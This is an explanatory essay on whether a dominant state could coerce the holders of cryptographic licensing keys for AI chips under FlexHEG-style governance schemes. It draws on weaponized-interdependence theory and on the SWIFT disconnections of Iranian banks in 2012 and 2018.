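# Could a dominant power coerce the holders of AI chip licensing keys? The precedents of SWIFT, ASML and Tokyo Electron

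## AI chip licensing keys and the holders who might be coerced

A licensing key is a secret cryptographic key whose signature an AI chip needs before it will run certain work or accept new rules. Some proposals for governing AI would split the signing power among several states, so that no government could decide alone what the most powerful chips may do. The arrangement depends on these key holders making their own decisions, but a strong state could pressure a weaker one to sign a rule it opposes, or to withhold a signature it wants to give, by threatening to shut its banks out of dollar payments or stop its supply of chips.

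No joint custody scheme for AI chip licensing keys appears to exist yet, so there is no direct evidence of whether the holders could be coerced. The closest precedents involve other products and services that a few companies control and many countries need. The United States pressed SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging service carries payment instructions between banks, to disconnect Iranian banks. It also pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict what ASML and Tokyo Electron, two makers of chipmaking machines, could sell to China. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of pressure "weaponized interdependence." How well these precedents apply to chip keys depends on what the keys would do and who would hold them.

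### How a chip can require a signature

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the huge volume of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Developers of large models link many thousands of these chips together in data centres.

A digital signature is a way to prove who approved a message. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the message. The public key can be shared with anyone. It lets them check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since, but it does not let them forge a signature. A manufacturer can therefore build a regulator's public key into a chip without revealing the regulator's private key.

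A licence is a signed message that might name the chip, the work it permits and its expiry date. The chip checks the signature and the date, and runs the work only if both are valid. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this an operating licence in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, and note that Kulp and colleagues called a similar mechanism offline licensing in a 2024 working paper for the research organisation RAND.

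Because a chip's licence expires, a key holder can shut the chip down by not renewing the licence. An authority could in principle send a command to stop, but the owner controls what information reaches the chip, so the command might never arrive. The owner wants a renewal, however, and cannot produce one alone. Petrie and colleagues conclude that letting a licence lapse is the only reliable remote off switch. A state that wants chips shut down therefore need only persuade or frighten key holders into withholding renewals.

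Licences can be broad or narrow. A chip might need one for any computation, only for very large training runs, or for one particular run that the authority has reviewed beforehand. Petrie and colleagues also sketch a fallback called a baseline ruleset, which would always allow the chip to perform a set of small or known-safe computations, even without a licence. Expanding that set would reduce what anyone gains by controlling the keys.

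### FlexHEG and its ruleset

Offline licensing only lets an authority allow or refuse a chip's use. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues developed in a series of reports for the British research funding agency ARIA, would do much more. Each AI chip would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could sign statements about the chip's work, so an owner could prove to a foreign government that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else about the model.

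The guarantee processor could also enforce a ruleset, a program that determines what the chip may do. A rule might cap the computation used for any one model, or stop a training run unless the developer carries out certain tests along the way. Whoever can change the ruleset has great power over everyone who owns the chips. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that should be, with options ranging from the owner alone to "a quorum of states".

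*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a simple version of the second arrangement. When assembling each guarantee processor, the factory would install the public keys of a small group of major states or blocs, called the approvers. A new ruleset would take effect only if every approver signed it. Each ruleset would expire after a limited time, such as three months, and the owner would then have to install a new one. If the approvers could not agree on a replacement, some fraction of them, such as a majority, could extend the existing ruleset, so that no single approver could halt the system by refusing to sign.

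So this design has one signing rule for making changes and an easier one for continuing as before. A coercer would care a great deal about which rule it faced.

### Thresholds

Such a signing rule is called a k-of-n threshold, meaning that any k of the n key holders can together produce a valid signature, but fewer cannot. Suppose the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each hold one share. With a 2-of-3 threshold, any two of them can approve a licence or a new rule. The United States cannot do so alone, and Japan cannot block the other two if they agree. Changing the threshold changes who can approve decisions and who can block them.

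| Threshold | Who can approve | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | Any one holder | All three, acting together |
| 2-of-3 | Any two holders | Any two holders |
| 3-of-3 | All three, acting together | Any one holder |

Engineers can make a chip require approval from several key holders in two ways. The chip can store three public keys and count the signatures it receives, or the holders can each keep a share of one private key and combine their partial results into a single signature. The second method leaves the chip only one signature to check, but in many versions nobody can tell from that signature which holders took part, which would matter in a dispute about who had given in to pressure.

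Whether a high signature threshold protects chip users depends on what is being signed. For changes to the ruleset, Aarne and Petrie want every approver to agree, so that no state can write its own political aims into everyone's chips. For operating licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so that chips would be disabled only if all of those states refused. Both arrangements are meant to ensure that restricting people requires wide agreement. Petrie and colleagues also mention requiring all or most of a set of governments to sign licences, as a way of making the issuers answerable to one another, but this would let a minority disable chips by refusing to sign.

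### What exists in late 2026

Very little of this is in use, though some components are on sale. Petrie and colleagues point to confidential computing, a set of hardware features that encrypt data while a chip processes it and let others verify the chip's configuration. Location tracking is the most developed component. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, later named Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers track their GPUs across data centres. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025) reported that Nvidia said the software contained no "kill switch".

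On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States, but gave no start date. The software already monitors more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Its location estimates are accurate to within about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but Fleet Intelligence does not give anyone the power to stop a chip from running by withholding a signature.

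Congress is close to putting chip tracking into law to combat smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether advanced chips sent abroad have been illegally diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that periodic audits at the customer's site would count as such a mechanism under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department could therefore satisfy the law without adding anything to the chip.

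Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the stronger options are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

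On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other bills, the MATCH Act, deals with the machines that ASML and Tokyo Electron sell. By 4 December congressional leaders had not released the text of the defence bill, and none of the three chip bills was law.

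FlexHEG is still only a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they warn that the physical security and verification methods could take several years to develop. They sketch one possible path, in which commercial demand for secure chips and American export controls produce the first working systems, governments then require them in certain foreign data centres, and international control comes only later. In that case, the United States would probably hold the first licensing keys. Other states would be negotiating from a weak position, because they would be asking for a share in a system that the United States already ran.

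### Why share the keys at all

A government that can license chips on its own has no obvious reason to share control. The case for sharing is that rival states do not trust each other to keep promises about AI. They could in theory appoint a neutral referee, but Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find one that every major power would accept. Chips with a jointly controlled ruleset would serve instead of a referee. A state that had agreed to a limit could not suddenly drop it, because it could not rewrite the rules alone. Smaller states would then have some reason to believe larger states' promises.

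Aarne and Petrie give particular weight to countries that are militarily strong today but "falling behind in AI". Such a country may fear that its rivals' technology will soon make its army, or even its nuclear deterrent, worthless, and may be tempted to use force while it still can. A share of the signing power would give it a lasting say in how others use AI, and so a reason to wait. One version they discuss is a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing licences. The veto would give lagging states something to bargain with when they ask the leaders to slow down or share technology, though Aarne and Petrie do not expect anyone to use it regularly.

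Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states may see a binding ruleset as an infringement of sovereignty, and that any country able to make its own chips could leave gradually by producing chips without the mechanism. On balance, they think an agreement based on verification alone, without enforcement on the chip, would probably be more stable, since the other parties could respond at once if somebody broke it. It would also largely remove the problem of coerced keys. Petrie and colleagues observe that verification alone gives states no coercive power they did not already have.

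If states choose joint control, the benefits depend on each holder being able to use its share as it sees fit. A lagging state gains no bargaining power from its veto if the leading state can dictate when to use it. The lagging state might even be worse off than with no share, because the chips would accept its coerced signature as consent. Aarne and Petrie's basic design gives some protection because they assume that the approvers are major states or blocs "with significant negotiating leverage". Smaller countries could act together as one approver, which would make them harder to coerce individually, though each would control only part of a vote.

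### What counts as coercion

Coercion here means getting a key holder to use or withhold its share by threatening to make it worse off otherwise. The result can be a forced approval, where enough holders sign something they would otherwise refuse, or a forced block, where enough holders withhold signatures they would otherwise give.

Bribery, persuasion and theft can achieve the same result as coercion by different means. A bribe offers the holder a gain, and refusing it leaves the holder no worse off. Persuasion changes the holder's view of what it ought to do. Theft bypasses the holder, because anyone with a copy of the key share can sign without asking. A stolen copy can only add a signature, though, whereas a threat can also stop the rightful holder from signing.

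Whether an offer is a bribe or a threat depends on what the holder could otherwise have expected. The dominant power, meaning the state with the most leverage over the other holders, might promise a country new AI chips in return for its signature. If the country had never been able to buy such chips, the promise is a bribe. If its companies have bought them for years and built their data centres around them, the same promise amounts to a threat to cut them off. Real negotiations usually mix the two, often with some honest persuasion, and a government that has given way has a strong incentive to say that it was convinced.

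A chip cannot distinguish a coerced signature from a willing one, because both are mathematically valid. Showing coercion therefore requires evidence from outside the cryptography, including some sign of a threat, such as a draft law, a penalty or an official's warning, and some reason to think that the holder would have acted differently without it.

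## How control of a hub turns into power over others

A threat against a key holder works only if the state making it can do serious harm. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) trace that ability to the networks that carry money, information and goods between countries. Much of the traffic passes through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch what others send through it or shut them out.

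### Why networks grow hubs

A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman draw on research into many kinds of large networks, which finds that a few nodes usually have far more ties than the rest. One cause is preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to connect to nodes that already have many ties. In the simplest models, the probability is proportional to the number of ties, so a node with ten ties is twice as likely to attract the next newcomer as a node with five, and small early leads grow. Network effects have a similar result. A service has them if it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a payment messaging system does when more banks join.

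Users then find it hard to leave, which economists call lock-in. A rival has to offer something better and persuade many users to switch at about the same time, because a bank gains nothing from a new system that its partners do not use. Farrell and Newman expect hubs to resist change in the short to medium term, though they think states will abandon a network once the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits.

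SWIFT grew this way, and nobody planned it as an instrument of state power. European and American banks set it up in 1973 because they feared depending on a messaging system that First National City Bank of New York was developing. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. Law also contributed to its growth. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and pressed it to open its membership, after which still more institutions came to depend on it. *Constructing a global panopticon* (Heath, 2025) argues that legal decisions at critical points in SWIFT's history created the conditions for weaponizing it.

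Hubs cluster in a few rich countries, above all the United States. Farrell and Newman attribute this partly to American and other Western companies leading in the relevant technologies when the latest wave of globalization began, with their early leads compounding. They think only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China can gain much from controlling hubs. Some markets have no hubs. Many countries sell oil, for example, so no single point controls the trade.

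In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2021 volume he edited with Farrell and Newman, Drezner suggests that countries join a network more readily when private organisations run it and no government has yet used it to coerce others. States have rarely succeeded in weaponizing energy and transport networks, where governments are more heavily involved and potential users are warier. States invited into a chip key scheme would know about the danger from the start, so the weaker ones could stay out or demand protection before joining.

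### What a state can do with a hub

Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways to exploit a hub. The first, the panopticon effect, is gathering information from what passes through it. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. Before the First World War, London was the centre of world trade finance and insurance, so British military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how they might interrupt the flow. American intelligence agencies later had a similar view of the internet, which Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called "a home game for us".

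The chokepoint effect means cutting others off from a hub or penalising their use of it. The harm depends on how hard the hub is to bypass.

To use either effect, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, domestic institutions that can give orders to whoever runs it, and laws and norms that permit those orders. The United States had jurisdiction over most of the large internet companies, and after September 11, 2001 it gained broad legal powers to collect their data. But it had no agency that could routinely make them cut foreigners off, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. It could therefore exploit the panopticon effect but not the chokepoint effect.

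The European Union had less say over SWIFT than the United States did, even though SWIFT's headquarters were on EU territory. The EU's financial regulation was fragmented, and it had no equivalent of the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the US Treasury agency that runs American sanctions. According to Farrell and Newman, the EU controlled SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously on formal sanctions, with the United States prodding them.

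### Market size and trade dependence

Older accounts of economic power do not involve hubs. A country with a large market can threaten to close it to foreign companies. A country can also exploit one-to-one dependence, where a trading partner needs its goods and has no other supplier. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman described such a strategy, showing how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain the most leverage over its neighbours (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*).

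Control of a hub gives a state influence over dealings in which it has no part. If the United States only forbids its own banks to deal with an Iranian bank, that bank can still look for partners in Turkey or India. But if SWIFT disconnects the bank, it loses its usual way of sending payment instructions to those partners too. Drezner adds that a country can escape dependence on one supplier more easily than dependence on a network that everyone else uses.

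In practice a dominant power combines these sources of leverage. Clayton and colleagues argue that a country's threats are stronger when it controls several things the target needs, because it can threaten to withhold them all at once. A minority key holder, a weaker state whose share of the key cannot produce a valid signature alone, might be threatened with losing dollar payments, chips and export markets together.

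### When several states share a hub

Some hubs fall under more than one government. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, but for years it also kept a copy of its records in Virginia. Farrell and Newman expect governments that share jurisdiction over a hub to need each other's cooperation. They predict that the United States and its allies can exercise both effects on SWIFT "so long as they agree", but that the United States will exploit the panopticon effect on the internet even without its allies' consent.

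The SWIFT prediction matters for joint custody of chip keys because, if a state cannot use a shared hub against its partners' wishes, dividing the signing power should protect the weaker holders. But the evidence for this prediction is thin. Farrell and Newman call their case studies a "plausibility probe", and they knew how both cases had turned out. In 2012 the United States and the EU agreed to cut off Iranian banks, and SWIFT did so. In 2018 they disagreed, and SWIFT still cut off important Iranian institutions under the threat of American sanctions.

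The 2018 episode counts against the prediction in its simple form. Farrell and Newman say the politics had become "more complex", and doubt the EU could build the institutions it would need to challenge the United States. Their second condition suggests a narrower rule, that a partner that disagrees can prevent the use of a shared hub only if it can protect the hub's holder from punishment. On that reading, a formal share in the signing power would give a state little protection unless it could also withstand the dominant power's retaliation for refusing.

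### Using a hub and coercing its holder

The term "weaponized interdependence" covers two acts. A state may use a hub against a target, as when Iranian banks lose access to SWIFT. It may also coerce the chokepoint holder (the firm, state or body that directly controls the hub) into acting against that target. When the holder is a domestic company, the government can order it to act. When the holder is abroad, the government needs leverage over it, such as the holder's need for dollars or American parts. Secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign parties for dealing with a sanctioned target, work this way.

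Two sources suggest that holders are easier to coerce than targets. Drezner observes that the first Trump administration's financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although its secondary sanctions had worked against American allies in Europe. Clayton and colleagues found a similar split when they used large language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, while Chinese firms responded to export controls on semiconductors by doing more research and development. Western firms may have complied less than these reports suggest, because companies have reasons to look compliant in public.

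This is partly because the demands differ. A company asked to drop some customers loses much less than a government would by giving up a nuclear programme. Drezner also summarises earlier research which found that sanctions work better when the demand is clear, other states support it, nobody steps in to help the target, and the two sides expect little future conflict. Allies usually expect less conflict with each other than enemies do, so a government may give in more readily to an ally because it does not fear that the ally will later use the concession against it.

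Key custody raises the same two possibilities. The holders could jointly refuse to license chips in a hostile country, using the keys as a chokepoint against the owners of those chips. The United States could also coerce a holder, for example by threatening Japan until it joined the refusal. Minority holders are exposed to this second possibility, so the record of pressure on firms such as SWIFT and ASML is more relevant to them than the long record of sanctions that failed to change the policies of Iran or Russia.

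Key custody would make coercion easier in some ways, because a demand for a signature is clear and the coercer would usually see at once whether it had been met. But the stakes might be much higher than in the precedents. A share in the keys could be a country's main protection against a rival's AI, and its government might accept heavy losses before giving that protection up.

Controlling a chokepoint does not by itself enable a country to resist coercion. ASML buys essential optical, laser and electronic parts from other specialised companies, which *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes as "asymmetric interdependence, not complete autonomy". In the newsletter essay *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj writes that having ASML has arguably led to more pressure on the Dutch. Holding a key share could likewise expose a country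 to demands it would not otherwise face.

### Does overuse weaken the hub?

Farrell and Newman warned in 2019 that the more a state exploits its hubs, the more others will try to do without them. They thought the greatest danger to American power would come from allies, who can build credible alternatives. The historian Harold James develops this argument in the 2021 volume: "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse" (quoted in *The New Network Literature*, Stuster's 2021 review of the book).

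Stuster doubts that overuse is the cause. A rising power such as China would probably build its own institutions even if the United States had never cut anyone off, because the possibility of being cut off is reason enough. He also notes that the alternatives had achieved little by 2021. European governments set up a channel for trade with Iran to get around American sanctions, but many European companies left Iran anyway.

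Even a small alternative may weaken a dominant power's leverage. Clayton and colleagues argue that this leverage falls steeply once the power loses near-total control of an input. If it controls 95 percent of the supply, the target has almost no other source, but at 85 percent the target has a real choice. By their reasoning, a Chinese payment system's growth from 1 to 10 percent of the world market would reduce American power more than any later growth of the same size. They say, for example, that Russia suffered less from the financial sanctions of 2022 because it had developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014.

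The alternatives that help a minority key holder are substitutes for whatever the dominant power threatens to withhold. A country with a modest second source of chips and payment services might be able to refuse a demand it would otherwise have to accept. Clayton and colleagues also conclude that a dominant power can gain by credibly limiting its own use of coercion, because others then stay in its network. The United States might show restraint in a joint key scheme for the same reason, because if it forced one holder to sign, others might leave and make chips without the mechanism.

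Farrell and Newman wrote in their 2025 Foreign Affairs cover story, *The Weaponized World Economy*, that other countries had begun to use against the United States the methods it had long been eager to use on them. Their original theory allowed for this, since it listed China among the growing hub powers. The dominant power in a key scheme might therefore also face threats from other holders.

### Power without influence

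A second criticism, from Bruce Jentleson, another contributor to the 2021 volume, is that Farrell and Newman measure a state's power without paying enough attention to whether it gets what it wants. Drezner largely agrees. He argues that control of a hub makes a government more likely to attempt coercion, but that the conditions for success remain much the same as for ordinary sanctions. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) identifies a gap in the theory that helps explain this weakness. The theory treats a target's response as a result of its position in the network and leaves out its internal politics.

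Farrell and Newman say their 2019 article offers no precise predictions of how rivals will respond, only an account of how national institutions and network positions will shape those responses. This is a serious gap for anyone designing a key scheme, because the theory can identify which holders a dominant power could hurt but not which would give in. That may depend on a holder's parliament, its courts or an approaching election.

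### Network position or market power?

Some scholars think ordinary market power explains more than network position. Mertens, in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, points out that a company may sell one product that is a potent chokepoint and another that buyers can easily replace, a difference the company's network position cannot explain. Mertens instead looks at individual products and finds four sources of chokepoints: network effects, technological advantages, raw materials found in only a few places, and monopsonies, where a single buyer dominates a market. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, return to one-to-one relationships and model power as the result of unequal dependence on imports.

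*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) gives some support to the network view. It locates a country's power in the whole world trade network, and finds that the trade balance between two countries explains almost none of the difference in power between them. This finding does not refute Liu and Yang, because two countries can have balanced trade and still depend on it very unequally.

In *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, the closing chapter of the 2021 volume, Farrell and Newman respond to a related complaint, that people now apply their term to every kind of economic pressure. They distinguish traditional sanctions, which deny a target access to a domestic market, from a newer kind that denies it access to the networks underneath the global economy, such as dollar clearing, messaging systems and fibre-optic cables.

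By that definition, SWIFT is a much better example than ASML. Banks use SWIFT largely because other banks do. Chipmakers buy ASML's most advanced machines because they can't readily get equivalent ones elsewhere, which is closer to Mertens's technological advantage. The difference affects how long a chokepoint lasts, because rivals of SWIFT have to persuade thousands of banks to move, while rivals of ASML have to solve hard engineering problems and build new production capacity.

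Being able to manage without a hub may not protect a key holder from coercion by a dominant power. A country that could do without SWIFT might still give in to pressure if its factories depended on American parts or its exporters on American customers.

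## How SWIFT came to cut off Iranian banks

SWIFT carries messages between banks, while the money moves separately. When a Turkish importer pays a German manufacturer, the importer's bank sends a SWIFT message giving the payer, the recipient and the amount. The banks involved then adjust the balances of accounts they hold with one another, known as correspondent accounts. A bank that loses access to SWIFT keeps the money in those accounts, but has to find slower and less secure ways to tell its partners what to do with it.

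### Who owns and oversees SWIFT

SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law. According to its page on sanctions, about 2,400 financial institutions own it and elect a board of 25 directors, who represent banks around the world. It connects more than 11,000 institutions. The central banks of the G-10, a group of eleven rich countries, oversee SWIFT together with the European Central Bank, with the National Bank of Belgium in the lead. They mostly check that SWIFT is secure and reliable. In 2012 they added a wider forum for sharing information, which included the central banks of China, India, Russia, Turkey and six other economies.

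SWIFT describes itself as a neutral utility with no authority to make sanctions decisions. As a Belgian company, it must follow EU regulations. But its owners are banks, and most large international banks need correspondent accounts in the United States to make dollar payments. The US government can therefore pressure SWIFT through its owners and directors, without going through Belgium.

SWIFT's owners cannot easily switch to another system. The legal scholar Joanna Caytas, whom Farrell and Newman quote, sees a "near-complete lack of alternatives with comparable efficiency" and compares disconnection to crossing the nuclear threshold.

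### Secret subpoenas for payment records

The first governments to see a use for SWIFT wanted its data. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks instead. Farrell and Newman report that it held off government pressure for much of the decade.

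Within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began sending SWIFT subpoenas, legally binding demands for records, to search for terrorists' payments. SWIFT could not easily refuse because it kept a full copy of its records in Virginia, where American courts could enforce the subpoenas. The Treasury kept this effort, the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, secret for nearly five years, although some of the central banks overseeing SWIFT knew about it.

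The *New York Times* exposed the programme in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy regulator concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian data protection law by handing over the records. Belgian and American law had conflicted, and SWIFT had obeyed the United States, which could seize its servers.

SWIFT then built a data centre in Switzerland, and at the start of 2010 it stopped sending copies of intra-European messages to Virginia. The Treasury now needed European cooperation to obtain them. EU governments signed an interim agreement with the United States in November 2009, but the European Parliament voted it down in February 2010. Parliament approved a revised agreement in July, and it took effect in August. The agreement requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check that each American request is necessary and as narrow as possible.

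US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner lobbied hard for the agreement. Farrell and Newman conclude that the dominant coalition in EU politics had quietly approved of the surveillance all along, provided that Washington shared what it found. Even so, moving the data gave the Europeans a say in the surveillance, which they had lacked for eight years. A key holder that stored a backup of its share in the United States would have the same weakness SWIFT had in 2001.

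### The 2012 disconnection

By 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions were using SWIFT. United Against Nuclear Iran, a pressure group led by prominent former American officials, wanted them removed. On 30 January 2012 the group wrote to SWIFT, accusing it of helping Iran pay for nuclear weapons and terrorism.

Three days later the Senate Banking Committee approved S. 2101 (2012), a bill that threatened SWIFT by name. It would have given messaging companies 90 days after enactment to stop serving Iran's central bank and other sanctioned Iranian banks. The president could then have sanctioned any company that continued, along with its directors and any shareholder with a significant interest. One of the laws the bill invoked allows the Treasury to close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in the United States. JTA's *Senate bill would target Iranian bank transactions*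 accordingly described the targets as banks with officers on SWIFT's board.

The president would not have had to use these powers, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Congress Readies Its Cudgel*. The senators also argued that SWIFT could act without a new law, because its rules let it expel customers who might damage its reputation. But SWIFT disconnected the banks only when the EU required it to.

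On 15 March 2012, six weeks after the committee's vote, EU member governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, adopted Decision 2012/152/CFSP. It banned companies from supplying "specialised financial messaging services" to Iranian banks under EU sanctions. White & Case (2012) identified the decision as the legal basis for the cutoff, and the Belgian Treasury confirmed that SWIFT had to comply. SWIFT announced the same day that it would disconnect the banks at 16:00 GMT on Saturday 17 March. Its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put the number of banks at about 30.

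SWIFT now cites *Council Regulation (EU) No 267/2012* (2012), dated 23 March. Article 23 freezes the assets of everyone on two lists, and its fourth paragraph forbids anyone to supply those listed with financial messaging. The EU can disconnect or reconnect a bank just by changing the lists.

The extent of American coercion in 2012 is debatable, because European governments had their own fears about Iran's nuclear programme and had already announced an embargo on Iranian oil. Farrell and Newman think the EU would probably not have acted on SWIFT without American pressure, but also that the United States might have struggled to act alone if Europe had been united in opposition.

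The threat to SWIFT's directors never became law. The full Senate passed the bill on 21 May, according to the Congressional Record's *Iran Threat Reduction Act of 2011* (2012), two months after SWIFT had disconnected the banks. Negotiators then dropped the directors from the draft, according to a news report reposted in Pundicity's *House Senate negotiators push to wrap up Iran*. The final law, enacted in August, commended the EU for its decision. A committee vote had been enough to raise the prospect of penalties, and Congress could soften them once it had the disconnection it wanted.

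The final law kept the threat to messaging companies, with an exception that later became important. Under 22 U.S.C. § 8726, the president may not punish a company that has cut off Iran's banks as its own country's law requires. The exception protected SWIFT only as long as the EU's list of banks was much the same as the American one. If the EU removed the banks from its list while the United States kept them under sanctions, SWIFT could be punished.

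### Reconnection in 2016

Iran made getting its banks back onto SWIFT a priority in the negotiations over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 it agreed to limit the programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU.

The EU passed the necessary legislation in October, but it took effect only after international inspectors verified on 16 January 2016 that Iran had met its commitments. The next day, SWIFT (2016) announced that banks no longer on the EU's list could reconnect after its usual technical checks, and that it would continue to exclude those still listed. As in 2012, SWIFT followed the EU's list and did not present the decision as its own.

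Reconnecting the banks took longer than disconnecting them. Some banks found that their Cisco networking licences had expired or that their software was out of date, according to Euromoney's *Banks frustrated as Iran's Swift return is held up*. Reconnections followed in February. The gap of nearly four years had hurt Iranian traders. "Nobody could pay Iranians via normal lines, not even in euros," a trader told Reuters, as quoted in MEED's *Iranian banks reconnect to Swift*.

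### The 2018 suspension

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal and gave companies up to 180 days to end their business with Iran. The EU, Britain, France and Germany wanted to keep the deal, and inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The EU left the Iranian banks off its sanctions list, so SWIFT had no European order to disconnect them and could no longer rely on the exception in the American law.

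The US government told SWIFT that it expected compliance and that SWIFT could face sanctions if it refused, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018). On 5 November, the day the American banking sanctions returned, SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks. It called the step "regrettable" and said it had acted for "the stability and integrity of the wider global financial system", without mentioning the American sanctions.

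This wording had a legal advantage, because an EU law known as the blocking statute forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions on Iran. SWIFT could not safely have given those sanctions as its reason, and it has kept to its position ever since. Its page on sanctions lists Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2022 and 2025 as the cases in which it disconnected banks "for sanctions purposes", but not Iran in 2018.

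The evidence of coercion is much stronger here than in 2012. SWIFT had received an explicit threat, and it suspended Iranian banks on the day the sanctions returned. It had reconnected many of them less than three years earlier, and no government with authority over it had told it to reverse that decision. SWIFT says it has no authority over sanctions, so it is hard to see why it would have suspended the banks without the threat.

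The suspension counts against Farrell and Newman's prediction that the United States and its allies must agree before they can cut banks off from SWIFT. The United States got an important part of what it wanted over the objections of SWIFT's home government and the EU. But SWIFT was probably easier to pressure than in 2012, because it had disconnected Iranian banks before and its members had less to lose now that many Western banks were avoiding Iran anyway. European opposition may also have limited the suspension, which covered only "certain" banks that SWIFT has not named.

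In 2012 SWIFT could tell its members that the law gave it no choice but to cut off Iranian banks. It could not say this in 2018, when European governments wanted it to keep serving those banks but could not offset the harm American sanctions could do to SWIFT or the banks that owned it.

### Why European countermeasures failed

The EU passed the blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it to the renewed Iran sanctions in August 2018. It bars European companies from complying with the American laws it lists, and stops European courts from enforcing judgments based on them. Companies can sue for losses the sanctions cause them. The European Commission can permit a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

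Under the EU's blocking statute, companies could be penalized whether or not they complied with American sanctions, but the American penalties were far heavier. Each EU country sets its own fines for breaking the statute, and none approached the nearly $9 billion that the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay in 2014 for violating American sanctions. Losing access to American finance could be worse than a fine. The French oil company Total abandoned a large Iranian gas project in 2018 after failing to obtain an American exemption. The company had said that US banks were involved in more than 90 percent of its financing operations.

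Breaches were also difficult to prove, because a company can leave Iran for ordinary commercial reasons. In November 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli Iran's branch in Hamburg. The bank sued, and in December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may end such a contract without giving a reason, but must prove it had another reason if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions. This made the statute easier to enforce, but it came three years after SWIFT's decision. However, the court also told the German judges to consider how much the company could lose from American penalties before forcing it to keep its customer.

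In January 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up a company in Paris called INSTEX to let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money into or out of the country. If a German company sold medicine to Iran and an Italian company bought Iranian pistachios, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller in euros, and a counterpart organisation in Iran would have the medicine importer pay the pistachio exporter. Because no bank would have to send a payment to Iran, the trades would not need SWIFT or dollars.

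INSTEX completed one transaction, in March 2020, for the export of medical goods worth about €500,000. Trade between the EU and Iran had been worth some €20 billion in 2017. Seven more European countries became shareholders, but the owners closed the company in 2023.

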